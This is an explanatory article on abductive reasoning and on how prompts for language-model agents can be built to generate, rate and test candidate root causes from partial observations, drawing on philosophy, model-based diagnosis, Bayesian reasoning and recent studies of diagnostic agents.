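# Abductive reasoning prompts for language-model agents: generating and scoring candidate root causes from partial observations

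## What is abductive reasoning, and why ask a language model to do it?

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them if it were true. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to a disease, and engineers from an error message to a fault. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In an abductive prompt, someone gives the model an incomplete set of observations and asks for a limited number of hypotheses that would explain them, with a rating of how well each one does so.

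*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, gives as its simplest example a web page that will not load. The browser shows an error, and the user infers that the Wi-Fi might be down, because one would expect an error if it were. The guess is sensible, but the website's server may have crashed, or an update may have disrupted the laptop's network settings, and either would produce much the same error. To tell these causes apart, the user needs another observation, such as whether the page loads on another device, or some sense of how often each fault occurs.

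Deduction runs in the other direction. If the Wi-Fi is down and no page loads without it, then the page will not load. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) defines induction narrowly, as inference that appeals only to observed frequencies. For example, the Wi-Fi caused most of last year's errors, so it probably caused this one. Abduction may use frequencies too, but unlike induction in this sense, it also appeals to explanation.

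Abduction also differs from deduction in that an extra premise can undo the conclusion. In the encyclopedia's example, two men who ended their friendship in a terrible row are later seen jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, that inference may no longer hold, even though every earlier premise is still true. Anyone who reasons from partial evidence runs this risk.

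### Peirce's schema

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. In a text of 1903, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he gave abduction a form in three lines, which in lightly modernised wording are:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The schema gives reason only to suspect that a hypothesis is true. Peirce held that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally", and an example in Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* shows why a stronger conclusion would be unjustified. A burning object goes out when someone puts it in a vacuum. This is expected if burning is combination with oxygen. It is also expected on the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, because a vacuum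 has no air to receive it. The schema therefore gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, even though they contradict each other.

Peirce wrote that an argument can be weak and still logical, provided no one presents it as stronger than it is. By that standard, a list of suspected causes is logical as long as it is presented as a list of suspicions. Writing "0.9" beside one of them adds a claim that the schema does nothing to support.

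A second gap in the schema is that it cannot produce new hypotheses. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Peirce himself concedes that the entire content of A has to be present in the premise. Frankfurt considered reading the schema as a filter for choosing which ideas deserve investigation, but he rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact and the filter would stop almost none of them. In *Peirce on Abduction*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, Igor Douven doubts that the filter would let so many through. Making a fact "a matter of course" might require explaining it satisfactorily, not merely entailing it, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do that. The filter reading seems more useful for diagnosis, but it leaves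 open who or what supplies the candidates.

### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation" made the reasoning comparative. On Harman's account, one starts from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that it is true. This conclusion is much stronger than Peirce's, and Harman required the reasoner to be able to reject all the rivals before drawing it. He mentioned that a better explanation might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more, but declined to go further. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that he neither defined these qualities nor said how to weigh one against another.

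The same chapter objects to defining abduction so that it requires ruling out rival hypotheses. When scientists hear of a rival hypothesis, they sometimes reply that their experiment already rules it out, and sometimes that it is a good point and they need to run another experiment. Scientists who give the second reply had still reasoned abductively, but were not yet justified in accepting their conclusion. Likewise, a model that names one cause without considering any other has performed an abduction, but it is not justified in drawing Harman's conclusion that the cause is the true one.

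Peter Lipton divided inference to the best explanation into two stages, in which the reasoner first generates a limited set of competing hypotheses and then infers the best one. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds two qualifications. The first is that the hypotheses must compete, since two compatible explanations can both be true. For example, a server may be short of memory and also have a bad network card. The second is that the best hypothesis must be good enough. Scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the available explanations, and an engineer can just as reasonably close an incident as "cause unknown". Even the best hypothesis may be false if the true cause was never on the list. Lipton also distinguishes the explanation that would give the most understanding from the one most likely to be correct.

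"Abduction" now means both forming hypotheses and choosing among them, partly because Peirce used it both ways. Salimi and colleagues quote him describing it in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Most scholars think he was mainly describing how hypotheses are formed. An entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, interprets him as including both, where choosing means deciding which hypotheses merit further scrutiny. In most modern philosophy, the word means justifying a hypothesis, which is closer to choosing one than to forming one.

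Research on language models has the same ambiguity. According to Salimi and colleagues, some studies have a model choose the best explanation from a given set, while others have it write its own, and both call the task abduction. These tasks require different abilities. A doctor who always picks the right disease from a list of four may still fail to think of it without the list. The survey therefore splits abduction into generation, which produces the candidates, and selection, which chooses among them. An abductive prompt with ratings requires the model to do both, often in a single reply.

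### Bayes' rule

Probability theory offers a precise way to do the selecting. It needs three quantities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply the prior by the likelihood, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

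P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the vertical bar means "given". To return to the web page, suppose that there are only three possible causes, and that a tablet on the same Wi-Fi also fails to load the page. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the tablet failing too | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wi-Fi is down | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.84 |
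| The website's server is down | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.14 |
| The laptop's settings are wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.715, which is P(E), and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The tablet's failure nearly rules out the laptop as the cause. It doesn't help distinguish between the other two causes, since either would make that failure certain. The Wi-Fi is still six times as probable as the server only because it was six times as probable before the evidence. So a hypothesis can explain the evidence perfectly and still be improbable. The calculation also assumes that the three causes are the only ones; any cause missing from the table should have a share of the probability.

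### Root causes and partial observations

The first thing anyone notices in a failure is usually several steps away from the root cause, the fault that started it. Suppose an online shop's payment page times out because the database has no free connections, and a code change two hours earlier had stopped the program from closing them. The code change is the root cause, while the timeouts and the exhausted database are symptoms. An engineer who stopped at the exhausted database would still have found something true and useful, since restarting it would bring the shop back for a while.

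An investigator works from partial observations, which are records that cover only some of what happened. One service may keep no logs, another may keep them for only an hour, and the person who changed the system may be unavailable. A hypothesis can fit everything in the record and still be false, because the evidence that would refute it is missing. Doctors face the same problem when a test that could rule out a diagnosis has not been ordered yet.

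### Automated diagnosis before language models

Computer programs diagnosed faults long before language models existed. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, divide these older programs into heuristic and model-based systems. Heuristic systems follow the steps that experts say they use to solve a problem. One example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that dealt with bacterial infections. Model-based systems reason from a description of how the device should work.

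The classic theory of model-based diagnosis is Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). It starts with a description of a system and an observation that conflicts with how the system should behave, then looks for the components whose abnormal functioning would explain the conflict. Formally, a system consists of a list of components and a set of logical sentences that say how each component behaves unless it is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that, if these are abnormal and all the others are normal, the description no longer contradicts the observation. Minimal means that dropping any member of the set brings the contradiction back.

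The standard example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return 10, which is binary for two. Suppose it returns 01 instead, so that both digits are wrong. Gate X1 feeds both halves of the circuit, so a wrong signal from X1 alone would make both digits wrong. Otherwise, there must be two faults, one in X2, which produces the right-hand digit, and one in either A2 or O1, which are on the path to the left-hand digit. Anyone with the wiring diagram can confirm that these are the only three minimal diagnoses.

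In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published procedure could miss some diagnoses under certain conditions, and they supplied a revised procedure with a proof that it is correct. They could prove the error and fix it because Reiter's theory defines the complete list of diagnoses.

However, the guarantee covers only what the description includes. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. A program with only those seven planets as its components could have identified any of them as the cause, but every such diagnosis would have been wrong. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Large software systems pose the same problem daily, because their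 parts change all the time, a complete logical description rarely exists, and the fault may well be in something that nobody listed.

### What a language model adds

A language model can propose causes without such a description. Its training text includes manuals, bug reports and medical case reports, and from an error message and a few lines of log it can suggest an expired security certificate or a full disk without anyone having listed these as possibilities. It can therefore supply the hypotheses that Peirce's schema assumes are already available. It also works directly on evidence in ordinary language, such as a customer's complaint or a nurse's note, which someone would have to translate into logic before Reiter's method could use it.

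In Reiter's theory, a candidate that fails to remove the contradiction is not a diagnosis. A language model's text generation doesn't include this check. The model can write that a full disk explains the error when the disk belongs to a machine that never handled the request, and the sentence will read as smoothly as a true one. Generating text this way doesn't guarantee that the candidates would explain the observations or that the list is complete. Nor does it guarantee that a self-rating, the number or label a model gives its own hypothesis, is accurate, because the model generates the rating the same way.

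Developers have two common ways to make a model reason more carefully. One is a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, in which it can work through what each hypothesis would predict. The other is to run the model as an agent, which acts step by step through tool calls and reads the results before it answers. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for the free space on a disk, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The written record of the reasoning, calls and results is a trace, which need not reflect the computation inside the model.

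An agent can therefore test the full-disk hypothesis, whereas a model answering a single prompt can only state it. But the agent gathers observations one at a time, in an order that depends on its earlier guesses, so an early guess influences which evidence it ever sees. Salimi and colleagues argue that the usual tests of abduction don't capture this kind of reasoning, because they pose one fixed question and take one answer.

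## How is an abductive prompt built, step by step?

In a typical abductive prompt, the model has to list the observations, propose several hypotheses, rate them, put everything in a fixed format and name a test to run next. Each part is there to prevent a particular mistake. An invented case shows how the parts work. A shop's checkout times out. The shop's database has reached its limit of open connections, so a program that needs a new one has to wait until another closes. The shop's other pages work. An engineer gives these facts to a model, along with the following prompt, which is also invented:

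> 1. List the facts shown in the records, one per line, as O1, O2 and so on, with the source of each. List your assumptions separately, as A1, A2 and so on. Treat anyone's opinion about the cause as an assumption.
> 2. Propose up to three root causes that work in different ways. For each, describe the chain of events from the cause to the observations. Add H0, "something else".
> 3. Compare the hypotheses. For each, give the observations it explains, those that count against it and the assumptions it needs. Rate its fit to the observations as high, medium or low. Say separately how common such a fault is here, or write "unknown".
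> 4. Name one check that should turn out differently under the two leading hypotheses, and give the result expected under each.
> 5. Return a table with one row per hypothesis, followed by the check. When a new observation arrives, add it to the list and repeat steps 2 to 4.

### Observations and assumptions

The first step is to label observations and assumptions separately, so that guesses aren't treated as facts. In the checkout case, the engineer has three observations: the timeouts (O1), the exhausted database connections (O2) and the working pages (O3). The other pages may still work because the shop serves them from stored copies, without opening a new connection. That is an assumption (A1), because nobody has checked it.

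Bug reports often include a theory about the cause, and a model may adopt it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that diagnoses software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system first rewrites each report to include only the symptoms. Only one agent sees the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence both for and against that theory.

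In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter saw the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the full report offered three hypotheses, which all followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect. An agent that read a version rewritten to include only the symptoms found it: above a certain speed, the software stopped searching for terrain the truck couldn't drive on. The rewrite removed the reporter's opinion about why the speeding mattered but kept the fact that the truck was speeding, which was the clue. Discarding the reporter's theory can also be a mistake. In another incident, the agent assigned to check that theory was the only one to produce a hypothesis that both human experts gave full marks.

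A model can also invent a fact to save a hypothesis. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling. Asked whether he had made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny, one model chose the star, supposing that he had seen its reflection in the water. If the prompt makes the model list such assumptions, readers can see how much the answer depends on them.

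### Several distinct hypotheses

The prompt asks for several hypotheses to prevent anchoring, which means sticking with an early hypothesis despite alternatives or contrary evidence. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) identified 16 reasoning failures in agents diagnosing faults in cloud software, and anchoring was among those most closely associated with wrong answers. They counted an agent as anchored if it had the chance to explore but considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives.

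The hypotheses also have to differ. "The connection pool is exhausted" and "too many connections are open" are two descriptions of O2, and neither is a root cause. Asking for a mechanism, the chain of events from cause to symptom, makes this kind of repetition easier to spot. In the checkout case, the three mechanisms are:

- **H1, a code leak:** the checkout code opens connections and fails to close them, until none are free.
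- **H2, a slow payment provider:** the checkout code keeps a connection open while it waits for the provider to approve each payment, and the provider has become slow.
- **H3, a traffic surge:** more customers are checking out at once than the database has connections for.

A mechanism also gives the engineer something to check. In one example from Riddell and colleagues' list, an agent blames a machine's heavy disk use for delays in a service that does not run on that machine. An engineer could catch this error by checking a map of the system.

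Asking for a list of hypotheses in one reply may work better than asking for one hypothesis several times, because current models tend to repeat themselves. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved graph-colouring puzzles that have many correct solutions. Every answer was correct, but eight attempts at a puzzle produced only 1.16 different solutions on average. Diagnosis is a different task, but an engineer who asks the same question eight times may well get the same cause eight times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that a list may reduce this repetition, because models could describe a range of possible answers in one reply even when they failed to produce that range over repeated calls. Using a second model should help too, since two models together found more solutions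 in the puzzle study than either did alone.

Some prompts ask for a probability beside each item to get more varied answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this technique, called verbalized sampling, as a remedy for repetitive answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as asking for a plain list. When GPT-4o, now an old model, could give up to 20 answers, its coverage was 67% with a plain request and 62% with probabilities. So there seems to be little reason to ask for probabilities just to get a more varied list.

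The invented prompt says "up to three" so that models don't have to add poorly supported hypotheses to reach a fixed number. When Riddell and colleagues required exactly three, models often proposed a second or third with weak evidence. The entry H0 is the catch-all hypothesis that the cause is not on the list. It has no mechanism, so it can't explain anything, but it is included to remind the reader that the list may be incomplete.

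### Ratings on named criteria

A score of 0.8 for a hypothesis could mean that it explains every observation, that faults of this kind are common, or that nothing counts against it. If the prompt names these criteria, the model has to address each one separately. Naming criteria may also improve the model's judgement. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dalal and colleagues in which explicit criteria for the best explanation improved models' evaluation of everyday explanations.

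Coverage of the evidence is one of the easier criteria to check because it can be counted. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, a second model lists the details in the observations and marks which ones the reasoning addresses, and the score is the fraction addressed. Salimi and colleagues used this score to train small models, but a prompt can ask for the same list. An engineer can check "H1 explains O1 and O2" much more easily than "explanatory power: 0.8". However, the score can include details that the reasoning mentions but doesn't explain.

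The prompt should also ask for evidence against each hypothesis, because a model can otherwise stop after finding support for just one. Seegers and colleagues require at least one counter-evidence entry for every hypothesis, even if it only records that the agent found none. In the checkout case, O3 counts against the traffic surge, since a surge would probably slow the other pages too.

### A fixed output format

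A fixed format keeps a model from leaving out the inconvenient parts. Software can reject an answer with an empty counter-evidence field, whereas a gap in a well-written paragraph is easy to miss. The format also allows programs to compare hypotheses from different agents field by field. For the checkout case, the table might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Explains | Counts against it | Assumes | Fit | How common |
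|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: code leak | O1, O2, O3 | None found | A1 | High | Unknown |
| H2: slow payment provider | O1, O2, O3 | None found | A1 | High | Unknown |
| H3: traffic surge | O1, O2 | O3 | A1 | Medium | Unknown |
| H0: something else | – | – | – | – | Unknown |

The last column is "unknown" in every row because the engineer supplied no history of past faults. A model could fill it with guesses based on its training text, but those would describe shops in general. H1 and H2 have identical rows, so the evidence so far favours neither over the other.

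Some fields in a root-cause report are more useful to readers than others. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had agents write reports on failed tests at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. Each report gave one root cause, with fields for confidence, evidence, reasoning steps, next steps, assumptions and limitations. Six practitioners read reports on two real failures. They found the evidence field one of the most valuable, because it pointed them to the relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the cause. The confidence value was hard to interpret, and one practitioner found the reasoning steps "slightly unnatural". The practitioners also suggested hiding the assumptions and limitations at first, which would shorten the reports but might mean that readers never see them.

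### A test between the leading hypotheses

H1 and H2 explain the observations equally well, so the engineer needs another observation that would differ depending on which is true. One candidate is the list of open connections. If the payment provider is slow, most connections should belong to checkout requests that are still waiting for it. If the code has a leak, many should belong to requests that have already finished.

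Without this step, an agent can easily gather evidence that looks useful but doesn't help it choose between hypotheses. More timeouts in the log would fit H1 and H2 equally well. Restarting the database would be worse, because it would erase the list the agent could have used to tell them apart.

Peirce would have assigned this step to a kind of reasoning other than abduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on him, he held that abduction supplies the hypothesis, deduction works out its testable consequences, and induction checks them to reach a verdict. The named test also helps people reading the answer. Practitioners in Jansson and colleagues' study said that the next steps helped them understand how the agent had interpreted the failure.

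### Repeating the steps after new evidence

After the engineer checks the connections, the result becomes O4 and the model repeats the earlier steps. This is meant to prevent a failure to update, in which a model keeps a claim that later evidence has contradicted. In one of Riddell and colleagues' examples, an agent assumes a service runs on one machine, learns from a tool that it runs on another, and still relies on the first in its final answer.

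The model should reconsider the hypotheses as well as the ratings. Suppose most of the open connections turn out to belong to a sales report that someone started that morning, which none of the three named hypotheses predicted. If the model only adjusted its ratings, it would have to choose among three poor explanations. Repeating step 2 would allow it to add the report as a fourth.

### One call or several

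A single call can produce both the hypotheses and the ratings, which saves a call, but the model then rates each hypothesis just after arguing for it. With separate calls, the second can receive the hypotheses without those arguments. The two steps are defined by their inputs and outputs. *AbductionBench* (2026), a collection of abduction tests, defines generation and selection the same way and does not claim that a model has two matching internal stages.

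Seegers and colleagues don't let agents score their own hypotheses, because language models' confidence values are poorly calibrated (they don't match how often the model is right). After duplicates are merged, a separate model compares the hypotheses on five criteria: explanatory power, balance of evidence, how specific the mechanism is, how well the evidence separates the hypothesis from the alternatives, and whether the hypothesis fits the recorded times and places. The ratings are ordinal, so they show the order of the hypotheses but not how far apart they are. A fixed formula then combines the ratings with the number of agents that proposed each hypothesis.

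The researchers compared this system with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and produced and ranked three hypotheses by itself. On 12 past incidents, the larger system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses 10 times and the single agent 8 times. The single agent also ranked its hypotheses poorly. Its second hypothesis pointed to the right part of the code in 8 incidents, and its first in only 6.

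This is weak evidence for separate rating, because the larger system also had more agents, different instructions and a much larger budget, with a median cost of $8.69 per incident against $0.94. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that with 12 incidents, a gap of two might be chance. Counting agreement between agents can also rank a correct hypothesis too low. In the ramp incident, only one agent found the defect, and the system ranked its hypothesis third.

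Jansson and colleagues also compared a single agent with a team of agents that divided the work into finding the test data, identifying the devices, reading the logs and writing the report. The practitioners preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the team's report for the other. The team took about 130 seconds per report, compared with about 40 for the single agent, and cost roughly twice as much. Neither study moved only the rating into its own call, so it is still unclear how much that step contributes.

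### Rating the list together or each hypothesis alone

A separate rating call can cover the whole list of hypotheses or just one. Salimi and colleagues treat these as different tasks in their survey. Given the whole list, the model picks or ranks candidates, whereas given a single hypothesis, it judges whether that explanation is acceptable, so several can pass.

Rating hypotheses one at a time is risky because merely presenting a claim can make a model more confident in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 trivia questions and had it rate ten candidate answers to each,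 one at a time. The ratings for a single question often added up to more than 100%, even though the method discounted duplicate answers. The total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong.

The same thing could easily happen with the checkout. A model shown only H1 may notice that a leak explains everything and rate it 0.8, and it may do the same for H2 when shown only that. Wang and Stengel-Eskin address this by having the model rate the alternatives too and dividing by the total when it exceeds 1. They collected the ratings one at a time, so their results support comparing a claim with its rivals but don't show that a model does this well when it rates them all in one call.

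Joint rating has its own weaknesses. Models acting as judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, which is one reason Seegers and colleagues use only ordinal ratings. Rating the hypotheses again in a different order would expose some of this bias. A joint rating also depends on which other hypotheses are in the list, so a mediocre hypothesis can look strong beside two bad ones. Joint rating still seems the better default for choosing which hypothesis to investigate first, because that choice requires comparing them.

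### Three published designs

*Peircean Abduction* is a free practitioners' tool on PyPI, the public index of packages for the programming language Python. It divides the work into three phases:

1. **Register the anomaly.** The model states what is surprising and what it would have expected instead, and scores the surprise from 0 to 1.
2. **Generate hypotheses.** It writes five by default, each with a prediction that someone could test.
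3. **Evaluate them.** It selects the best explanation, with PyPI listing explanatory power, simplicity and testability as the criteria. A "council" of simulated critics, such as an empiricist and a sceptic, can join in.

A user can also run all three phases in one step. By default, the tool writes prompts for the user to give to a model and doesn't call one itself, according to PyPI.

Peircean's developers say that the tool prevents "lumping", where a model combines different possibilities in one vague answer. The tool's website, *The Anomaly Is The Signal*, illustrates this with an invented collision between a dead satellite and a space station, in which the satellite fired its thruster ten seconds before impact. An ordinary model mentions a malfunction and a deliberate command in the same parenthesis. Peircean lists a deliberate strike and a faulty script as separate hypotheses, and recommends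 checking the radio logs for a signal sent to the satellite. It selects the strike because that explains the direction of the burn, even though it gives the faulty script the highest prior. Choosing a cause with a lower prior may be reasonable when deciding what to investigate, but concluding that it was the cause would need more justification. The developers chose this single example, and they report no accuracy results, although the package includes a command for running benchmarks.

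The second design is "reasoning-abductive", a skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description. The full text, ClaudSkills' *Abductive Reasoning*, has four stages: describe the anomaly, generate hypotheses, evaluate the evidence and choose the best explanation. The model must give at least five hypotheses, each with a mechanism, from at least three categories, such as technical faults and market changes. It then scores each hypothesis from 0 to 1 on explanatory power, simplicity, coherence with other known facts, testability and prior probability, and a formula combines the scores. If the best explanation has a confidence below 0.6, the model must flag the result as inconclusive. The skill lists the mistakes it is meant to prevent, including anchoring and stopping at the first plausible cause.

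A fixed format does not prevent contradictions, as the skill's worked example shows. In the example, a company's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something, has fallen from 12% to 7%. The first stage records that the fall affected all groups of customers equally, but the evidence stage lists stable conversion on desktop computers. A competitor's pricing ranks third, with a confidence of 0.50, but also appears among the causes ruled out. Every field is filled in, so a program that checked only for missing fields would accept the answer. The skill is a community contribution, and ClaudSkills publishes no test of whether it helps an agent find the right cause.

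Riddell and colleagues wrote their prompt for research. It gives the agent a set of alerts and a description of the kinds of components in the system and how they can be connected. The agent looks up the details with tools, and must give a reason with every tool call. It then returns a ranked list of k hypotheses, with k set to three. Each hypothesis has four main parts:

- the component where the fault began
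- the type of fault, chosen from a list
- the path along which the fault spread
- a justification in words

The closed lists of components and fault types make the answers easy to mark, because the researchers know which fault caused the alerts. They also prevent the agent from answering "something else". The agent ranks its hypotheses but doesn't rate them, and the prompt has no fields for counter-evidence or a next test.

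Unlike the two practitioners' tools, this design has a large published test of 48,000 runs. Riddell and colleagues varied the models, the way the agents worked and the evidence, but kept the output requirements the same. The runs therefore can't show whether asking for three hypotheses, or for a path, improved the diagnoses.

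## Does the true cause make it onto the list?

A rating can only put the hypotheses on a list in order. If a sales report is holding the shop's database connections and isn't on the list, the engineer will start by investigating something that didn't happen, however careful the ratings are. The chance of a correct top hypothesis is a product of two probabilities:

P(top hypothesis is true) = P(true cause is listed) × P(true cause is ranked first | it is listed)

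Better ratings help only when the true cause is already on the list. If a model lists it in 70% of cases, even perfect ratings will put it first in only 70% of cases.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 Bas van Fraassen turned this point into an objection to inference to the best explanation. We can compare only the hypotheses that someone has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, we must already believe that the truth is probably on the list, and comparing the listed hypotheses gives us no reason to believe that. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) argues that the problem remains even if the best of all possible explanations is generally true, because the reasoner must also assume that the best explanation on the list is better than every explanation nobody thought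 of.

Some philosophers reject the objection. Peter Lipton argued that we can always compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with an example in which someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all this and "nobody broke in" explains none of it, so the break-in ranks higher. But any hypothesis that explains the evidence would rank above its negation in the same way, however far-fetched. The catch-all H0 in an abductive prompt has the same weakness as "nobody broke in", so a model that rates hypotheses on how well they explain the observations will tend to put H0 last, even when the rest of the list is poor.

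Lipton foresaw the difficulty and proposed an indirect comparison. If a more specific hypothesis, such as "someone broke in at noon", ranks above "nobody broke in", then "someone broke in" must also rank above "nobody broke in". Dellsén points out that this still involves comparing a hypothesis with "nobody broke in", which was the original problem.

Jonah Schupbach replies that the objection blames a form of inference for its poor inputs, when it should be judged only on how well it handles good ones. That may defend the rule of inference, but the engineer still has the wrong cause. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's reply unconvincing and argues instead that justification for an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals. Diagnosis lends this some support, since an engineer who undoes a suspected code change and sees the timeouts stop has evidence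 that didn't come from ranking a list.

Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. They may require the best hypothesis to be good enough in its own right, or conclude only that it is probably or approximately true. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, Davey (2024) adds the condition that the reasoner must have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually means waiting until late in an inquiry. By that standard, a single prompt and reply come too early to establish a root cause, but they can produce a list of suspects in Peirce's sense.

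### How probable is "something else"?

A catch-all hypothesis, "something else", makes any list complete by definition, but it is hard to assign a probability to. In the earlier web-page example, we would need its prior and the probability that the tablet would also fail if the cause were something nobody had thought of. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the second. The table shows how much invented values for these two numbers affect the result when the other three priors are scaled down proportionally to make room.

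| Prior of "something else" | Likelihood of the tablet failing too | Posterior: Wi-Fi | Posterior: server | Posterior: "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no catch-all) | – | 0.84 | 0.14 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The probability of the Wi-Fi fault ranges from 0.35 to 0.84, but it is always six times that of the server fault. A catch-all therefore changes the absolute probabilities of the named causes but not their ratios.

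Statisticians argued decades ago about the "something else" hypothesis, and Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints their discussion. One view was that it works well enough if you can sincerely consider it rather improbable. In the blog's 2017 excerpt, Dennis Lindley says that its prior can be any number except one, because the probabilities of the named hypotheses still hold conditional on one of them being true. George Barnard objects that if the prior "may be anything up to 1", posteriors from different experiments are no longer comparable.

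Lindley's reading is useful for interpreting an agent's ratings within one incident. For example, if the cause is on the list, it is probably the Wi-Fi. But Barnard's objection holds when comparing ratings across incidents. A rating of 0.8 for a code leak on Monday may not mean the same thing as 0.8 for a full disk on Tuesday, because Tuesday's list may be missing far more of the possible causes.

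The catch-all also has to change when someone thinks of a new cause. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed a form of Bayesian reasoning in which the new hypothesis gets its probability from the catch-all, while the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. In the checkout case, the sales report would get its probability from H0. Under suitable conditions, ordinary Bayesian reasoning is guaranteed to converge on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of it.

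### Do people and models notice what is missing?

People tend to give a catch-all too little probability. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed some participants a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start, a diagram that divides the failure into its possible causes. The tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a branch for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed, and should have added the probability of those three to "all other problems". In one comparison they should have given it about 47% but gave it 14%. Experienced car mechanics gave it about 22% instead of 44%.

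This experiment would be easy to repeat with a language model by asking it for probabilities with the full tree and then with the pruned one. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues ran a related test, reported in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*. They gave models 70 difficult case descriptions, mostly published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. Each came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, pooled from the suggestions of several language models in an earlier study. The correct diagnosis was missing from 18 of the 70 lists (26%), although the researchers hadn't removed it from any of them.

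The correct diagnosis was on the list in 52 of the 70 cases, so no model could have scored above 74% by choosing from these lists. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, chose it in 40 of those 52 cases (77%), giving an accuracy of 57% over all 70. The study also included models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The best of these, GPT-6 Luna through a special interface, chose correctly in 33 of the 52 cases, and Jev, a commercial decision model, in 26.

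In the other 18 cases, every option was wrong. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave their answer a probability of 0.90 or more in at least one of these cases, though five of the six did so only once. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability that high in only 1 of the 18 cases, compared with 23 of the 52 that had a correct option, and it was right in all 23. Its confidence therefore carried some information about whether the list had a correct option. Jev's confidence was less reliable. Its answers at 0.90 or above were correct 98.5% of the time on multiple-choice exam questions, which always include the correct answer, but only 85% of the time on cases where the diagnosis was listed and 79% over all 70 cases.

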